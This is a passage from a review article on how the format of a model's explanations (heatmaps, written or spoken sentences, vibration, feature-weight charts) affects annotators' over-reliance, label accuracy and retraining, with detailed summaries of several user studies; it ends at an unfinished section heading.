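# How the Format of a Model's Explanation Affects the People Who Label or Correct Its Outputs

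## How people label with a model's help, and how the effect of an explanation is measured

A machine-learning model that sorts photographs, flags abusive posts or extracts figures from tables usually learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answer. These people are called annotators. Labelling by hand is slow, so companies and researchers often have a model propose a label and ask an annotator to check it. This is called pre-annotation. Some systems also give a reason for the proposal, such as a sentence or a heatmap (also called a saliency map), which is a coloured overlay marking the parts of an image that most influenced the model. Designers hope that these reasons will help annotators catch the model's mistakes. Whether they do may depend on the explanation format, meaning how the reason is presented.

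In almost every such task, the annotator sees an item and a proposed label, with or without a reason, and then accepts, rejects or corrects the proposal. The result may become training data for the same model or its successor. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 crowdworkers a simple version of this task. The screen showed a table from a company report and a line giving the firm's greenhouse gas emissions for one year "according to the AI". Annotators clicked "correct" or "incorrect", and some also had to type the right figure whenever they chose "incorrect". The researchers had actually written the proposals by hand so that they knew which ones were wrong, and they included no reasons.

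Explanations became part of the workflow through research on interactive machine learning, which Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) survey in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*. EluciDebug, an early system for sorting email, showed users the words that pushed a message towards "work" or "personal" and let them raise or lower each word's weight, so they corrected the reason as well as the label. Its designers wanted explanations to be faithful and complete without overwhelming the user. Teso and colleagues note that these aims are in tension. Format matters because the same content may overwhelm people in one form but not in another.

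### Sense, code and content

An explanation's format combines a sense (sight, hearing or touch) with a code (words, pictures, charts or signals). The information conveyed is separate from the format, though experiments often change the sense, code and information together. In an invented example, a wildlife camera has photographed an animal at dusk, and a model proposes the label "coyote". The table presents this decision in four versions.

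| Version | What reaches the annotator | What it can carry | What it cannot carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (sight, picture) | A red patch over the tail | Where the influence lies and roughly how strong it is | What about the tail mattered, which other animal came close, how sure the model is |
| Sentence (sight, words) | "Coyote, not red fox: the tail has a black tip, not a white one. 70% sure." | A named feature, a comparison, a number | The exact outline of the region |
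| Speech (hearing, words) | The same sentence, read aloud | The same content, while the eyes stay on the photograph | Anything the listener missed, unless there is a replay button |
| Vibration (touch, signal) | Two short pulses, meaning "check this one" | One value from a small set that the annotator has learned beforehand | The tail, the fox, or any reason without a pulse of its own |

Only the written and spoken sentences differ in a single respect, the sense they use. The heatmap and the written sentence are both visual but differ in code and content, so if annotators do better with the sentence, the cause may be the words themselves or the mention of the fox and the 70%. The vibration differs from the heatmap in sense, code and content, and is closer to a warning light than to a reason. An experimenter can cut the sentence down to "the tail" to match the heatmap, but this removes the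 kind of information that sentences convey well. Matching is needed to find the cause of a difference, though a designer choosing between complete explanations can learn which one works from an unmatched comparison.

The literature does not always distinguish the sense an explanation reaches from the code it uses. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) sorts the explanations it reviews into text, graphics, video and voice. This list mixes senses with codes, since text and graphics are both seen, while text and voice both use words. Of the 85 articles that described their explanation design, only one used speech, so nearly everything known about format concerns explanations people look at.

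Even a well-run experiment can change an explanation's content along with its format. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, asked people whether the fat content of a plate of food exceeded a given percentage. A simulated AI recommended an answer and supported it with either four photographs of similar plates or a list of ingredients it had recognised. People caught more of the AI's errors with the photographs, but the design cannot show whether this was because pictures work better than words or because examples work better than rules.

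In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) kept the content of a model's suggestions the same and varied their presentation, though the suggestions came without reasons. Annotators assigned themes to quotations from community conversations. GPT-4's suggested themes appeared as a text list, as the same list with a note that it came from AI, or as labels already highlighted on the form. The majority of five annotators chose 40% of the model's labels when they saw no suggestions, and 81–87% when they did, depending on the presentation. Seeing suggestions affected people's choices much more than how the suggestions were presented, so a study of formats needs a group that sees no suggestions.

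### Counting right labels and surviving errors

Let *p* be the share of the model's outputs that are right, *a* the share of those right outputs that the annotator accepts, and *b* the share of wrong outputs that the annotator accepts. Over-reliance means accepting the model's output when it is wrong, so its rate is *b*. Under-reliance means rejecting the output when it is right, at a rate of 1 − *a*. (Beck and colleagues call the same two things undercorrection and overcorrection.) For a yes/no label, whoever rejects a wrong output lands on the right one automatically. Label accuracy, the share of labels that match a reference answer, is then

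*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*).

With many classes, the annotator must also find the right replacement. If the chance of doing so is *c*, the second term becomes (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)*c*.

In a hypothetical example, a model is right 80% of the time. Someone adds a persuasive sentence under each of its yes/no proposals, and annotators become more willing to accept them.

| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
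|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (*a*) | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (*b*) | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Label accuracy | 82% | 83.6% |
| Items where the model's own error survives | 10% | 14% |
| Items where the annotator spoils a right output | 8% | 2.4% |

The sentence raised label accuracy, the usual measure, but annotators now let through 14 model errors per hundred items, up from 10. In general, accuracy changes by *p* times the rise in *a*, minus (1 − *p*) times the rise in *b*, where *p* is the model's accuracy and *a* and *b* are the shares of its correct and wrong outputs that annotators accept. A one-point rise in *a* offsets a four-point rise in *b* at *p* = 0.8 and a nineteen-point rise at *p* = 0.95, so label accuracy is a weaker measure of over-reliance when the model is more accurate.

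When there are many classes, the annotator contributes even less. With *c* = 0.8, accuracy without the sentence drops to 80%, the same as if the annotator accepted everything without reading it.

Buçinca and colleagues' figures illustrate the formula, although their participants made decisions about food and nobody used the answers as training labels. The simulated AI was right on 75% of plates. With photographs, people were right on 78% of the plates where the AI was right and on 63% where it was wrong. With ingredient lists, the figures were 81% and 48%. The formula then gives overall accuracies of about 74% and 73%, a difference too small for an experiment of that size to detect. People failed to correct the AI's error on about 9% of all plates with photographs and 13% with ingredient lists.

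Beck and colleagues found the same pattern from a different cause. When annotators had to type the correct figure to reject a proposal, they rejected fewer. This left more model errors in the data, but annotators also changed fewer correct values. The two effects roughly offset each other. Accuracy was 68% with the typing requirement and 66% without it, and a regression with controls showed no difference.

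A single *b* also combines errors that annotators catch at very different rates. In the same experiment, annotators caught 82% of wrong figures that came from a misspelled digit, about 77% of those taken from the wrong cell of the table, and 31% of those that broke a rule about what counts as a valid value. An explanation that only helped annotators check digits would improve the average without helping them catch the rule violations, which they miss most often.

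Researchers do not agree on how to count over-reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten counted every acceptance of wrong advice, as *b* does. Ten others looked at what the person had thought before seeing the advice, and two used a scheme based on the technology's influence on the decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when a person's first answer is right, the advice is wrong and the person changes their mind. It does not count cases where the person was already wrong and the model confirmed their answer.

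The choice of denominator can change a result substantially. Suppose a model is wrong on 100 yes/no items. An annotator starts out wrong on 40 and doesn't change those answers, and starts out right on 60 but switches to the model's answer on 30 of them. Over-reliance is 70% under the first scheme (70 of 100) and 50% under the second (30 of 60). *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses another denominator, the cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. The denominator matters for small percentages too. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a question-answering study, reports two rates with different denominators. Teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right.

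Schemes that use a first answer need a two-step procedure, in which people answer alone and then see the advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments used this procedure. Pre-annotation normally shows the proposal from the start, so annotators have not committed to an answer that would give them a reason to examine conflicting advice. Two-step experiments may therefore overstate how well an explanation format would work in pre-annotation.

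When labels are more complex than yes or no, researchers can log how annotators edit the model's output. In a study of video annotation, *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), annotators accepted 24.2% of the model's segments unchanged and deleted none outright. They were clearly working, but they may still have started from the model's divisions of the video without asking whether they would have drawn the same ones.

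All of these measures need a reference answer from people who have not seen the model's output. Schroeder and colleagues evaluated GPT-4 with F1, which combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found. The same model scored 0.47 against labels from unassisted annotators and 0.79 against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions.

### Why surviving model errors cost more in retraining

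*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which push the labels in no particular direction, from systematic errors, which depart from the truth in a consistent and predictable way. For example, an annotator who hits the wrong key makes a random error, while a model that labels every dark-tailed fox a coyote makes a systematic one. An annotator who accepts the model's proposals passes its systematic errors into the data.

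*From Theory to Decision Rule* (Xu, James and Ryu, 2026) explains why the difference matters. If errors are independent of one another, each noisy label is worth some fraction of a clean one. For a balanced yes/no task with 10% of labels flipped at random, the paper's formula gives a fraction of about 0.53, so two such labels are worth roughly one clean label, and a model trained on enough of them will still learn the right rule. Errors that depend on an item's content do not cancel out. If the labeller goes wrong on every X-ray with the same ambiguous shadow, additional labels repeat the mistake, and the error rate of a model trained on them alone levels off at the labeller's own.

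Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels mostly find that errors that follow a pattern do more harm than random ones. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025), half the labels in a ten-class photograph collection were wrong. Accuracy was 85.35% when the wrong labels were random and 40.72% when all the wrong labels in a class named the same other class. That is an extreme test, and simple counting explains much of the gap. Random errors are spread over nine wrong classes, so the right label still outnumbers any single wrong one by nine to one, while consistent errors produce a tie. At a more realistic 20% of wrong labels, *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports a loss of 7.4 points when errors fell between easily confused topics and 3.4 points when they were random.

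The rule has exceptions. Xu and colleagues compared a medical image model's labels with labels containing random errors at the same rate. The model's errors did more harm on tissue slides and skin images but less on chest X-rays, where its crude split into normal and abnormal still carried information about each disease. In *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training*, Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026) found systematic errors more damaging than random ones in heart ultrasound, but a standard network still performed well with moderate levels of both.

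Training a model on its own uncorrected errors creates a further problem, because the wrong labels agree with what the model already computes. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) describes how a model that learns from its own labels grows more certain of its wrong predictions. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), a small model trained on its own answers to arithmetic problems. Its accuracy on the examples it had got wrong fell further with each round, but it still learned to solve longer problems as long as the errors stayed few. Training a different model does not remove the problem. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) trained small models to find names in text. On one collection, the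 language model that supplied the labels scored 66.2, a small model trained on those labels scored 65.5, and the same small model trained on clean labels scored 82.0.

In the invented example, the labels that can teach the model about its mistakes are those where the annotator overruled a wrong output, and these fall from 10 items in a hundred to 6. Ordinary quality control is unlikely to detect the drop, because it checks for disagreement between annotators, and annotators who have all seen the same proposal agree more. Schroeder and colleagues found that all five annotators agreed with 8% of GPT-4's labels when working unaided and with 38% when the labels were already highlighted. But the second data set contains far fewer random slips, and which of the two would train the better model depends on the task. None of these training experiments used labels from annotators who had seen explanations,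 so the effect of explanation format on retraining is an inference.

### What research on cognitive load predicts

Cognitive load is the demand a task places on working memory and attention. Cognitive load theory comes from research on teaching. *Evidence-based teaching*, a paper on medical education, distinguishes three kinds of load, which come from the difficulty of the material, the way it is presented, and learning itself. These add up, and if the total is too high, people learn less. An explanation's format affects the load from presentation. Because annotators are not students and nobody tests what they remember, the theory's predictions for labelling are reasonable but conditional guesses.

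The modality effect predicts that people understand a complex picture better when they hear the accompanying words than when they read them. *The Effectiveness of Health Animations in Audiences With Different Health Literacy Levels* gives the usual explanation, which is that sight and hearing have separate channels with limited capacity, so hearing the words leaves more visual capacity for the picture. The effect should hold for annotators when the item is visual, such as a photograph, and the words make sense only together with it. Speech is less attractive when the item is a paragraph of text, because the annotator must then read one set of words while listening to another.

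Even in classrooms the effect is not reliable. *The Interaction Between Text Modality and the Learner's Modality Preference* found no general difference in recall or comprehension between spoken and written text. Giving people both is not always better than giving them one. *Two types of redundancy in multimedia learning* reviews several studies in which adding written text to narration helped, but also one in which the group with written text alone did better than the group with both.

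Speech is also transient, so a listener has to remember a phrase like "not red fox" that a reader could look at again. This should matter when the message is long, when the listener has to compare its parts with one another or with the item, and when there is no replay. It should not matter for a three-word message. *Learning Word Meanings* gives indirect support. It found that people integrated new words better after studying them in writing, and the researchers suggest that written words, being less obtrusive, leave more time and memory for rehearsal. For a long spoken explanation of a picture, the two predictions conflict, and the theory does not settle which is right. One experiment tests this directly by giving people the evidence for an answer either by voice or on a screen.

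Density depends partly on time. In the psychologists Pierre Barrouillet and Valérie Camos's time-based account of working memory, what people hold in mind fades while their attention is elsewhere, and they refresh it when their attention is free. Load is the share of the available time during which a task occupies attention. A spoken explanation of 30 words, at an ordinary 150 words a minute, lasts 12 seconds. Beck and colleagues' annotators spent about 48 seconds on a table once they had settled in, so such an explanation would take up a quarter of their time. For someone sorting photographs at 15 seconds each, it would take up four-fifths, leaving little time to look at the photograph.

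This prediction holds only if people work at a fixed pace or are paid per item, which has a similar effect. People who set their own pace can slow down, so a dense message takes them longer but doesn't necessarily make them less accurate. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators took 54 seconds per quotation without suggestions and 78 with a text list, though an extra question about the quality of the suggestions accounts for some of the difference.

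None of this says much about vibration. The theory assumes one channel for sight and one for hearing, and has no place for touch.

### Measuring confusion, insecurity and effort

Confusion can mean two things, and each needs its own measure. A person may fail to understand an explanation, which researchers find out by asking, or an explanation may lead a person away from a correct answer, which researchers can detect only by checking the answers. The questions varied across the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed. Some studies asked people whether they agreed that an explanation was understandable, others asked whether it contained misleading or contradictory information, and one set of items combined distraction, confusion and feeling overwhelmed.

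The two kinds of confusion can occur separately. Buçinca and colleagues' participants rated their understanding about equally for photographs and ingredient lists, but their accuracy on the AI's errors was 15 points lower with the ingredient lists, which most of them preferred. A complete account also has to check the explanation itself, since a correct label can come with a wrong reason. An experiment on chest X-rays built this possibility into its design.

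Decision insecurity is doubt about one's own label. The most common measure is a confidence rating, which eight of Raees and Papangelis's 22 studies collected. Other measures are the option to answer "I don't know" and the time people hesitate. A rating after every item can be compared with whether that label was right. Schroeder and colleagues asked for only one rating, at the end, on a scale from 1 to 5, and in their main experiment confidence rose with every kind of suggestion. A single rating can't show whether annotators had become better at labeling or just more comfortable, and less doubt is an improvement only when the label is right. Hesitation is even harder to interpret. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people spent an average of 55 seconds on the tables they got right and the same on those they got wrong.

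The standard questionnaire for mental effort is NASA-TLX, on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. *Cognition in the cockpit* used it to compare ways of giving instructions in a flight simulator and found no significant difference between them, in the total score or on any item, but the groups were small, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Many studies of explanations use a simpler measure. Buçinca and colleagues asked one question about mental demand, on a five-point scale, and only in the part of their work where people predicted the AI's answers, so they have no effort ratings for the part where people made their own decisions.

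The scales differ, so a point on one has no fixed equivalent on another, and the word "confidence" may refer to the label, the task or the model. Ratings can rank the formats within one experiment, but the acceptance rates *a* and *b* are safer for comparing experiments, provided that both experiments counted the same cases.

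## A bar chart of feature weights for people training a classifier

Few experiments retrain a model on labels from people who have seen its explanations. Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) did this after every label in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*. Thirty-six people judged whether strangers earned more or less than $80,000 a year, and a third of them saw a bar chart of the features behind the model's guess. On average, the chart made no clear difference to the accuracy of their labels. It seemed to help people who were good at the task and mislead the rest, though the experiment was too small to confirm this.

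### Choosing which case to label next

Many examples teach a model very little, because it already classifies them correctly by a wide margin. Active learning saves work by selecting the cases that a person should label. Ghai and colleagues used the most common selection rule, uncertainty sampling. For each unlabelled person, a program takes the model's probability *P* that the income is above $80,000 and computes the entropy,

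−*P* log *P* − (1 − *P*) log(1 − *P*).

Entropy is highest at *P* = 0.5, so the annotator receives the case whose *P* is closest to 0.5. After the annotator labels it, the program retrains the model with the new label and selects the next case.

Annotators therefore see an unusual sample. A model that is right about 80% of people overall may be right about only half of those it is least sure of.

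### How the bars add up to a decision

The model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature value *x* by a learned coefficient *w*, adds up the products along with a constant *w*₀, and converts the total into a probability:

*z* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …, and *P* = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Each product is that feature's importance for that person. If someone's rescaled working hours are 0.5 and the coefficient is 0.8, hours contribute +0.4. The chart showed the five largest contributions, with green bars for those pointing to a high income and red bars for those pointing to a low one. An orange bar labelled "base chance" showed the constant *w*₀, which was negative because most people earn less than $80,000.

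Here is an invented profile, assuming that the features left off the chart cancel out.

| Bar | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Occupation: executive | +0.9 |
| Years of education | +0.6 |
| Hours worked per week | +0.4 |
| Age | +0.3 |
| Marital status: never married | −0.5 |
| Base chance | −1.9 |
| Total (*z*) | −0.2 |

Four of the five features point to a high income, but the total is below zero. The probability is 45%, and the model's answer is "less than $80,000". Someone who overlooked the orange bar would add the other five, get +1.7, and expect a probability of about 85%.

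Uncertainty sampling makes such charts common. It selects cases where *z* is close to zero, so the feature contributions must roughly cancel the base chance. When the base chance is −1.9, the feature contributions in nearly every selected case will add up to about 1.9 in favour of a high income, whichever answer the model gives.

One confused annotator wrote that "literally all of the information points to earning more than 80,000" when the model had answered "less". Only six of the 142 usable comments expressed this kind of confusion, but commenting was optional, so nobody knows how many people misread the bar without mentioning it. An extra note might not help much. In interviews for *Explanation Navigator* (2026), people read things into explanations that weren't there, and giving them a more suitable explanation did not reliably change how they read the original one.

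### The experiment

Ghai and colleagues recruited annotators on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk and assigned 12 to each of three conditions. One group saw only a census profile and chose the income level. Another also saw the model's prediction and judged whether it was correct. The third group saw the prediction and the chart, made the same judgement, and then rated the model's reasoning.

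Everyone first practised on 20 profiles, seeing the true answer after each, and could consult a document listing how often people with a given occupation, age or education earned above the threshold. They then labelled 20 cases for an early model and 20 for a late one, in random order. The early model had learned from two labelled examples and was right 50–55% of the time. The late model had received 200 correct labels from a simulation, and its accuracy had levelled off by then.

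The table shows the group averages, with the early model's figure first in each cell and the late model's second. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (Ghai, 2023), a dissertation that covers the same experiment, also gives the questionnaire results.

| Measure | No prediction | Prediction only | Prediction and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | 66.7% / 54.2% | 62.1% / 58.8% | 63.3% / 55.0% |
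| Agreement with the model | 55.0% / 47.9% | 58.3% / 55.8% | 62.9% / 60.0% |
| Trust in deploying the model (1–5) | 3.14 / 3.00 | 3.83 / 2.71 | 2.42 / 2.99 |
| Satisfaction (1–5) | 4.23 / 4.18 | 3.69 / 3.63 | 3.31 / 3.35 |
| Workload (1–5) | 2.08 / 2.25 | 2.71 / 2.67 | 3.00 / 3.14 |
| Model's accuracy after 20 labels | 67.0% / 80.4% | 64.2% / 80.8% | 64.0% / 80.3% |

Accuracy fell in every group with the late model, because a better model has low confidence only on harder cases. Even one of the researchers, who knew the data well, got only 75% of the selected cases right.

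For yes/no labels, how often people accepted right and wrong outputs can be calculated from their accuracy, their agreement with the model, and how often the model was right on the selected cases. The estimates here assume it was right on half of them, which is roughly what probabilities near 50% imply. With the late model, the prediction-only group accepted about 65% of right outputs and 47% of wrong ones, while the chart group accepted about 65% and 55%. With the early model, the chart group accepted more of both, at 76% of right outputs compared with 70%, and 50% of wrong ones compared with 46%. These are rough estimates from small groups, but they suggest that the chart made people more willing to agree with the model without making them much better at telling when it was right.

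The trust ratings look more favourable for the chart. People who saw only predictions trusted the early model more than the far better late one. With the chart, trust rose from 2.42 to 2.99 as the model improved, a pattern the researchers had predicted. Yet the chart group agreed with the early model more often than any other group, while trusting it least. The trust questions were about using the model as a whole, so a person could doubt it in general and still find each chart persuasive.

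### Who the chart helped

Ghai and colleagues compared the chart with the prediction alone, using practice scores as a measure of task knowledge. Annotators who had done well in practice labelled more accurately with the chart, and those who had done badly labelled less accurately. Each additional ten points in practice went with a shift of about seven points in the chart's favour (*p* = 0.03). The researchers had expected the opposite, that explanations would help less knowledgeable annotators most.

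The likely reason is anchoring, in which a person's judgement drifts towards an answer they have already seen. When annotators agreed with the model, the less knowledgeable ones were wrong more often if they had seen the chart, while the knowledgeable ones were wrong less often (*p* = 0.05). There was no similar split when annotators disagreed with the model. Someone who knows which jobs pay well can spot a bar that is too long, but someone who doesn't may take the same bar as evidence.

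Anchoring does more damage in active learning than in ordinary pre-annotation. When the model is 80% accurate, a one-point rise in the share of right outputs accepted offsets a four-point rise in the share of wrong outputs accepted, but when the model is right on half the cases, the same rise offsets only a one-point rise. Active learning selects examples the model is unsure about, so an annotator who correctly learns that the late model is about 80% accurate overall, and therefore defers to it, will produce labels that are little better than coin tosses. Those examples are also close to the model's decision boundary, so their labels have the most influence on where it moves.

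The chart group noticed some of the model's mistakes. For both models, they rated the reasoning higher when the prediction was right than when it was wrong. Their comments were also more varied than those of the prediction-only group, who wrote mostly about occupation. People with the chart objected to the weight on marriage, age or sex. Their most common request, made in 81 comments, was to lengthen or shorten a bar, usually for a single feature. Teso and Kersting (2019) had already proposed training models on corrections like these in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*. Ghai and colleagues trained their model only on the yes/no labels, not on the ratings or comments.

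### Effort and need for cognition

The chart group reported the highest workload and the lowest satisfaction. Only people who knew something about AI reported a clearly higher workload with the chart than without predictions, perhaps because they studied the charts more closely. Satisfaction was lower only among people with a low need for cognition, meaning they are less inclined to engage in demanding thinking. These people also found the task more tiring than others did, except when they saw the prediction alone. The researchers suggest that seeing only the prediction may suit them better.

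Some of the extra effort may have come from rating the model's reasoning after each case, which only the chart group had to do. The workload score is also based on only two questions from NASA-TLX, and the need-for-cognition score on two questions from a longer scale.

### What 12 people per group can establish

Each group produced 240 labels per model. Even if every label were independent, a difference in accuracy between two groups would have a margin of error of about nine points. The chart group was 1.2 points more accurate than the prediction-only group with the early model and 3.8 points less accurate with the late one. These results are compatible with a useful benefit, real harm or no effect. Detecting a five-point difference reliably would take at least 75 people per group, each producing 20 labels, and more if people differ much in skill.

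The result on task knowledge is also uncertain. That seven-point shift could plausibly be anywhere from about one point to twelve, and dividing a group into better and worse performers leaves only around six people on each side. The groups for AI experience are even smaller, because only 11 of the 36 annotators said they knew nothing about AI.

The researchers also tested every interaction between the condition and four factors (the model's stage, task knowledge, AI experience and need for cognition), then dropped those that were not significant. The initial models had 40 of these interaction coefficients across accuracy, agreement, trust, satisfaction and workload, and about two would pass the usual significance threshold by chance. The rise in trust is more credible than the knowledge split, because the researchers predicted the direction of the first and the second contradicts their prediction.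 Someone should replicate the split before designers rely on it.

For comparison, Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 330 people judging 40 images each to detect a small-to-medium interaction (*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, 2026).

### Did the retrained model suffer?

The early model improved by 13.7 points with labels from the no-prediction group, 11.7 with those from the prediction-only group and 11.8 with those from the chart group. These differences were not significant. The late model's accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points in any condition.

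This is weak evidence that anchored labels are harmless. The late model had already trained on about 200 correct labels and its accuracy had plateaued, so 20 more could hardly change it. Annotators labeled only 54–59% of those cases correctly, yet the model's accuracy barely changed. If near-random labels have so little effect on accuracy, it cannot show whether a chart makes labels slightly worse. Only the early model could still change enough to show an effect, and each person gave it just 20 labels.

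Corrections to the chart might matter more than the labels. *Active Learning++* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020) describes a follow-up simulation in which an artificial annotator ranked the features behind each label. A committee of ten models chose the next case to label, and models whose rankings matched the annotator's had more influence on the choice. The program needed 11.8 labels on average to reach a given score, compared with 25.9 without the rankings. But the artificial annotator was a model trained on half the data set, and it was right 84% of the time. The people in the earlier experiment were right far less often and usually commented on one feature, so their feedback would probably save less labelling.

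### Charts, text and later training loops

Ghai and colleagues chose a chart because they expected people to take in several weights at a glance, and thought a written version would be harder to read. They did not test this. Researchers have collected ratings of charts, text and speech for other tasks, but no published experiment appears to have given annotators in a live training loop the same reasons in different formats. Such an experiment could use many existing interfaces. In *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*, Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (2026) catalogued 184 papers on visual tools for machine learning from a single conference series. New training loops also keep appearing. *Why does this query need to be labeled?* (2025) describes one that explains why the program selected a case and lets labellers adjust the weights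 behind the selection.

*Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025), the closest live experiment, varied whether people saw GPT-4o's written reasons for its labels. Twenty people wrote instructions for GPT-4o to rate the sentiment of tweets, checked its labels, and revised the instructions at least four times. They then labelled 50 tweets by hand as a reference. GPT-4o's accuracy improved for 7 of the 12 people who worked without its reasons and for 2 of the 8 who read them. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. The researchers also counted two people who had been assigned to see the reasons but switched them off as part of the group without reasons, which weakens the random assignment.

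The results resemble anchoring. People who read GPT-4o's reasons made smaller changes to their instructions, and their labels agreed more with one another's. Each person's own labels served as the reference, so the reasons may have influenced the reference as well as the instructions.

Experiments with simulated updates have used other formats. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, asked people to give feedback on either the boxes a system drew around faces in photographs or the words it highlighted in textbook passages. The system's accuracy stayed at 80% throughout. In the photograph experiment, people thought it was getting worse, and those who redrew boxes described the change more negatively than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. In the passage experiment, people thought it was getting better, whatever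 kind of feedback they gave. The researchers attribute this difference to the task, since a face is either in the box or not, while which words are most relevant is partly a matter of opinion. Because format and task changed together, the experiments can't show whether boxes or words work better.

Pesenti and colleagues' 713 participants also corrected boxes around faces, this time in blurred images, and mostly did it well. In one of their two experiments, people who saw most of the errors early were less likely to accept misplaced boxes on difficult images. If that carries over to active learning, annotators who start with a weak model may later be less prone to anchoring than those who join once the model is good.

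Charts might also help annotators learn what they need to know to resist anchoring. *CoAX* (2026) used the same census data to compare two kinds of feature-based explanation. When later labelling without any explanation, people who had trained with either kind were more accurate than people who had never seen one. But they had also learned the right answers during their training, and in a live training loop nobody has those answers yet.

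## Reading or hearing the evidence for an answer

A model that answers questions from documents can show people the passage it used, so they can check whether the passage supports the answer. In *Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2021) compared reading and hearing the same evidence in a study of 525 people. A single sentence of evidence worked about equally well either way. A paragraph worked well on the screen, but listeners did little better with it than with a confidence figure alone. The participants only accepted or rejected answers, and nobody used their decisions as training labels.

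### How the experiment worked

The model, Dense Passage Retrieval, was among the best question-answering systems of 2020. It searched Wikipedia for passages similar to a question, then picked a few words from one of them as the answer. The questions came from people's Google searches, such as one about how many seasons the television series *Marco Polo* had.

The researchers hired 75 workers on Mechanical Turk for each of seven conditions. Each worker accepted or rejected 40 answers, the first four of which didn't count. Accepting a right answer earned 15 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 15 cents, and rejecting an answer paid nothing. The model was right on half of the questions, so a worker who accepted every answer would score 50% and earn no bonus.

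Five groups listened to a synthetic voice. One heard only the answer, and another heard the answer with the model's confidence. The other three also heard evidence: the sentence containing the answer (about 15 seconds), the whole passage (30 to 40 seconds), or a specially written summary the same length as the sentence. Two more groups read the sentence or the passage on a screen. Everyone who received evidence also received the confidence figure and the title of the Wikipedia article.

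The confidence figure was calibrated, meaning that the model should be right about 70% of the time when it gives an answer 70% confidence. Neural networks' raw scores often don't match their accuracy. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the scores of the candidate answers by a constant before converting them into probabilities, which keeps the answers in the same order. If two candidates score 4 and 2, the first has a raw probability of 88%, and dividing both scores by 2 lowers it to 73%.

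Calibrated confidence is a hard baseline for any explanation to beat. With these bonuses, a person who knew nothing about the topic could do reasonably well by accepting every answer with confidence above 50% and rejecting the rest.

### Length hurt listeners

| What people received | Accuracy | Median time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only, spoken | 57.2% | 10.2 s |
| Answer and confidence, spoken | 68.1% | 9.4 s |
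| The same plus a sentence, spoken | 75.6% | 24.3 s |
| The same plus a dense summary, spoken | 71.3% | 24.4 s |
| The same plus a paragraph, spoken | 70.4% | 44.9 s |
| The same plus a sentence, read | 74.7% | 10.4 s |
| The same plus a paragraph, read | 77.6% | 16.1 s |

Every other group did significantly better than the one that heard only the answer. People who heard a sentence of evidence did 7.5 points better than those given only the confidence, which was a significant difference, but people who heard a paragraph did only 2.3 points better, which was not. Listeners did significantly worse with the paragraph than with the sentence, so the extra length hurt them. They also did significantly worse with the paragraph than people who read it. Readers did 2.9 points better with the paragraph than with the sentence, but this difference was not significant, so the experiment does not show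 that the extra length helped them.

Listeners did worse even though they could replay the recording as often as they liked. They couldn't skim it, though, or jump back to one phrase. They were also slower than readers: at the median speeds, 40 answers take 30 minutes with the spoken paragraph and 11 minutes with the written one.

More than 85% of readers thought the paragraph's length was about right, compared with 30% of listeners. But in every group that received confidence or evidence, at least 80% of people called the responses helpful, so asking only about helpfulness would not have revealed most of these differences.

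Listening to long text doesn't always reduce accuracy this much. In *Hear Me Out*, Roy, Balayn and colleagues (2023) asked 49 crowdworkers to judge how relevant passages were to a search query. Search engines learn from such judgements, so this was a real labelling task, but the workers had no model output to check. Readers were right 68.4% of the time and listeners 65.9%. The researchers counted these results as equivalent because the difference fell within their preset margin of 7.5 points, which is slightly more than the 7.2 points González and colleagues' listeners lost with the paragraph.

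Readers and listeners were almost equally accurate, at around 61%, on passages of 90 to 120 words, or about 36 seconds of speech. On passages of 121 to 151 words, readers got 74% right and listeners 64%. This difference in individual accuracy was not significant, but the majority vote was right on 92% of these passages among readers and 79% among listeners. Listeners also took twice as long as readers.

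The difference between the two experiments may come from the tasks. A listener can often tell what a passage is about before it ends, and Roy and colleagues' listeners judged the longest recordings about two-thirds of the way through. But a single clause near the end may determine whether a passage supports a particular answer.

Listening also seems to have reduced people's doubts about their work, although listeners were no more accurate than readers. On seven-point scales, Roy and colleagues' listeners rated their own performance at 5.7, compared with 4.2 for readers, and they were less frustrated. Speech worked less well for people who did poorly on a test of ignoring distractions. These listeners were right 59.5% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the other listeners, but each group had only about a dozen people.

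### Why a denser summary did not help

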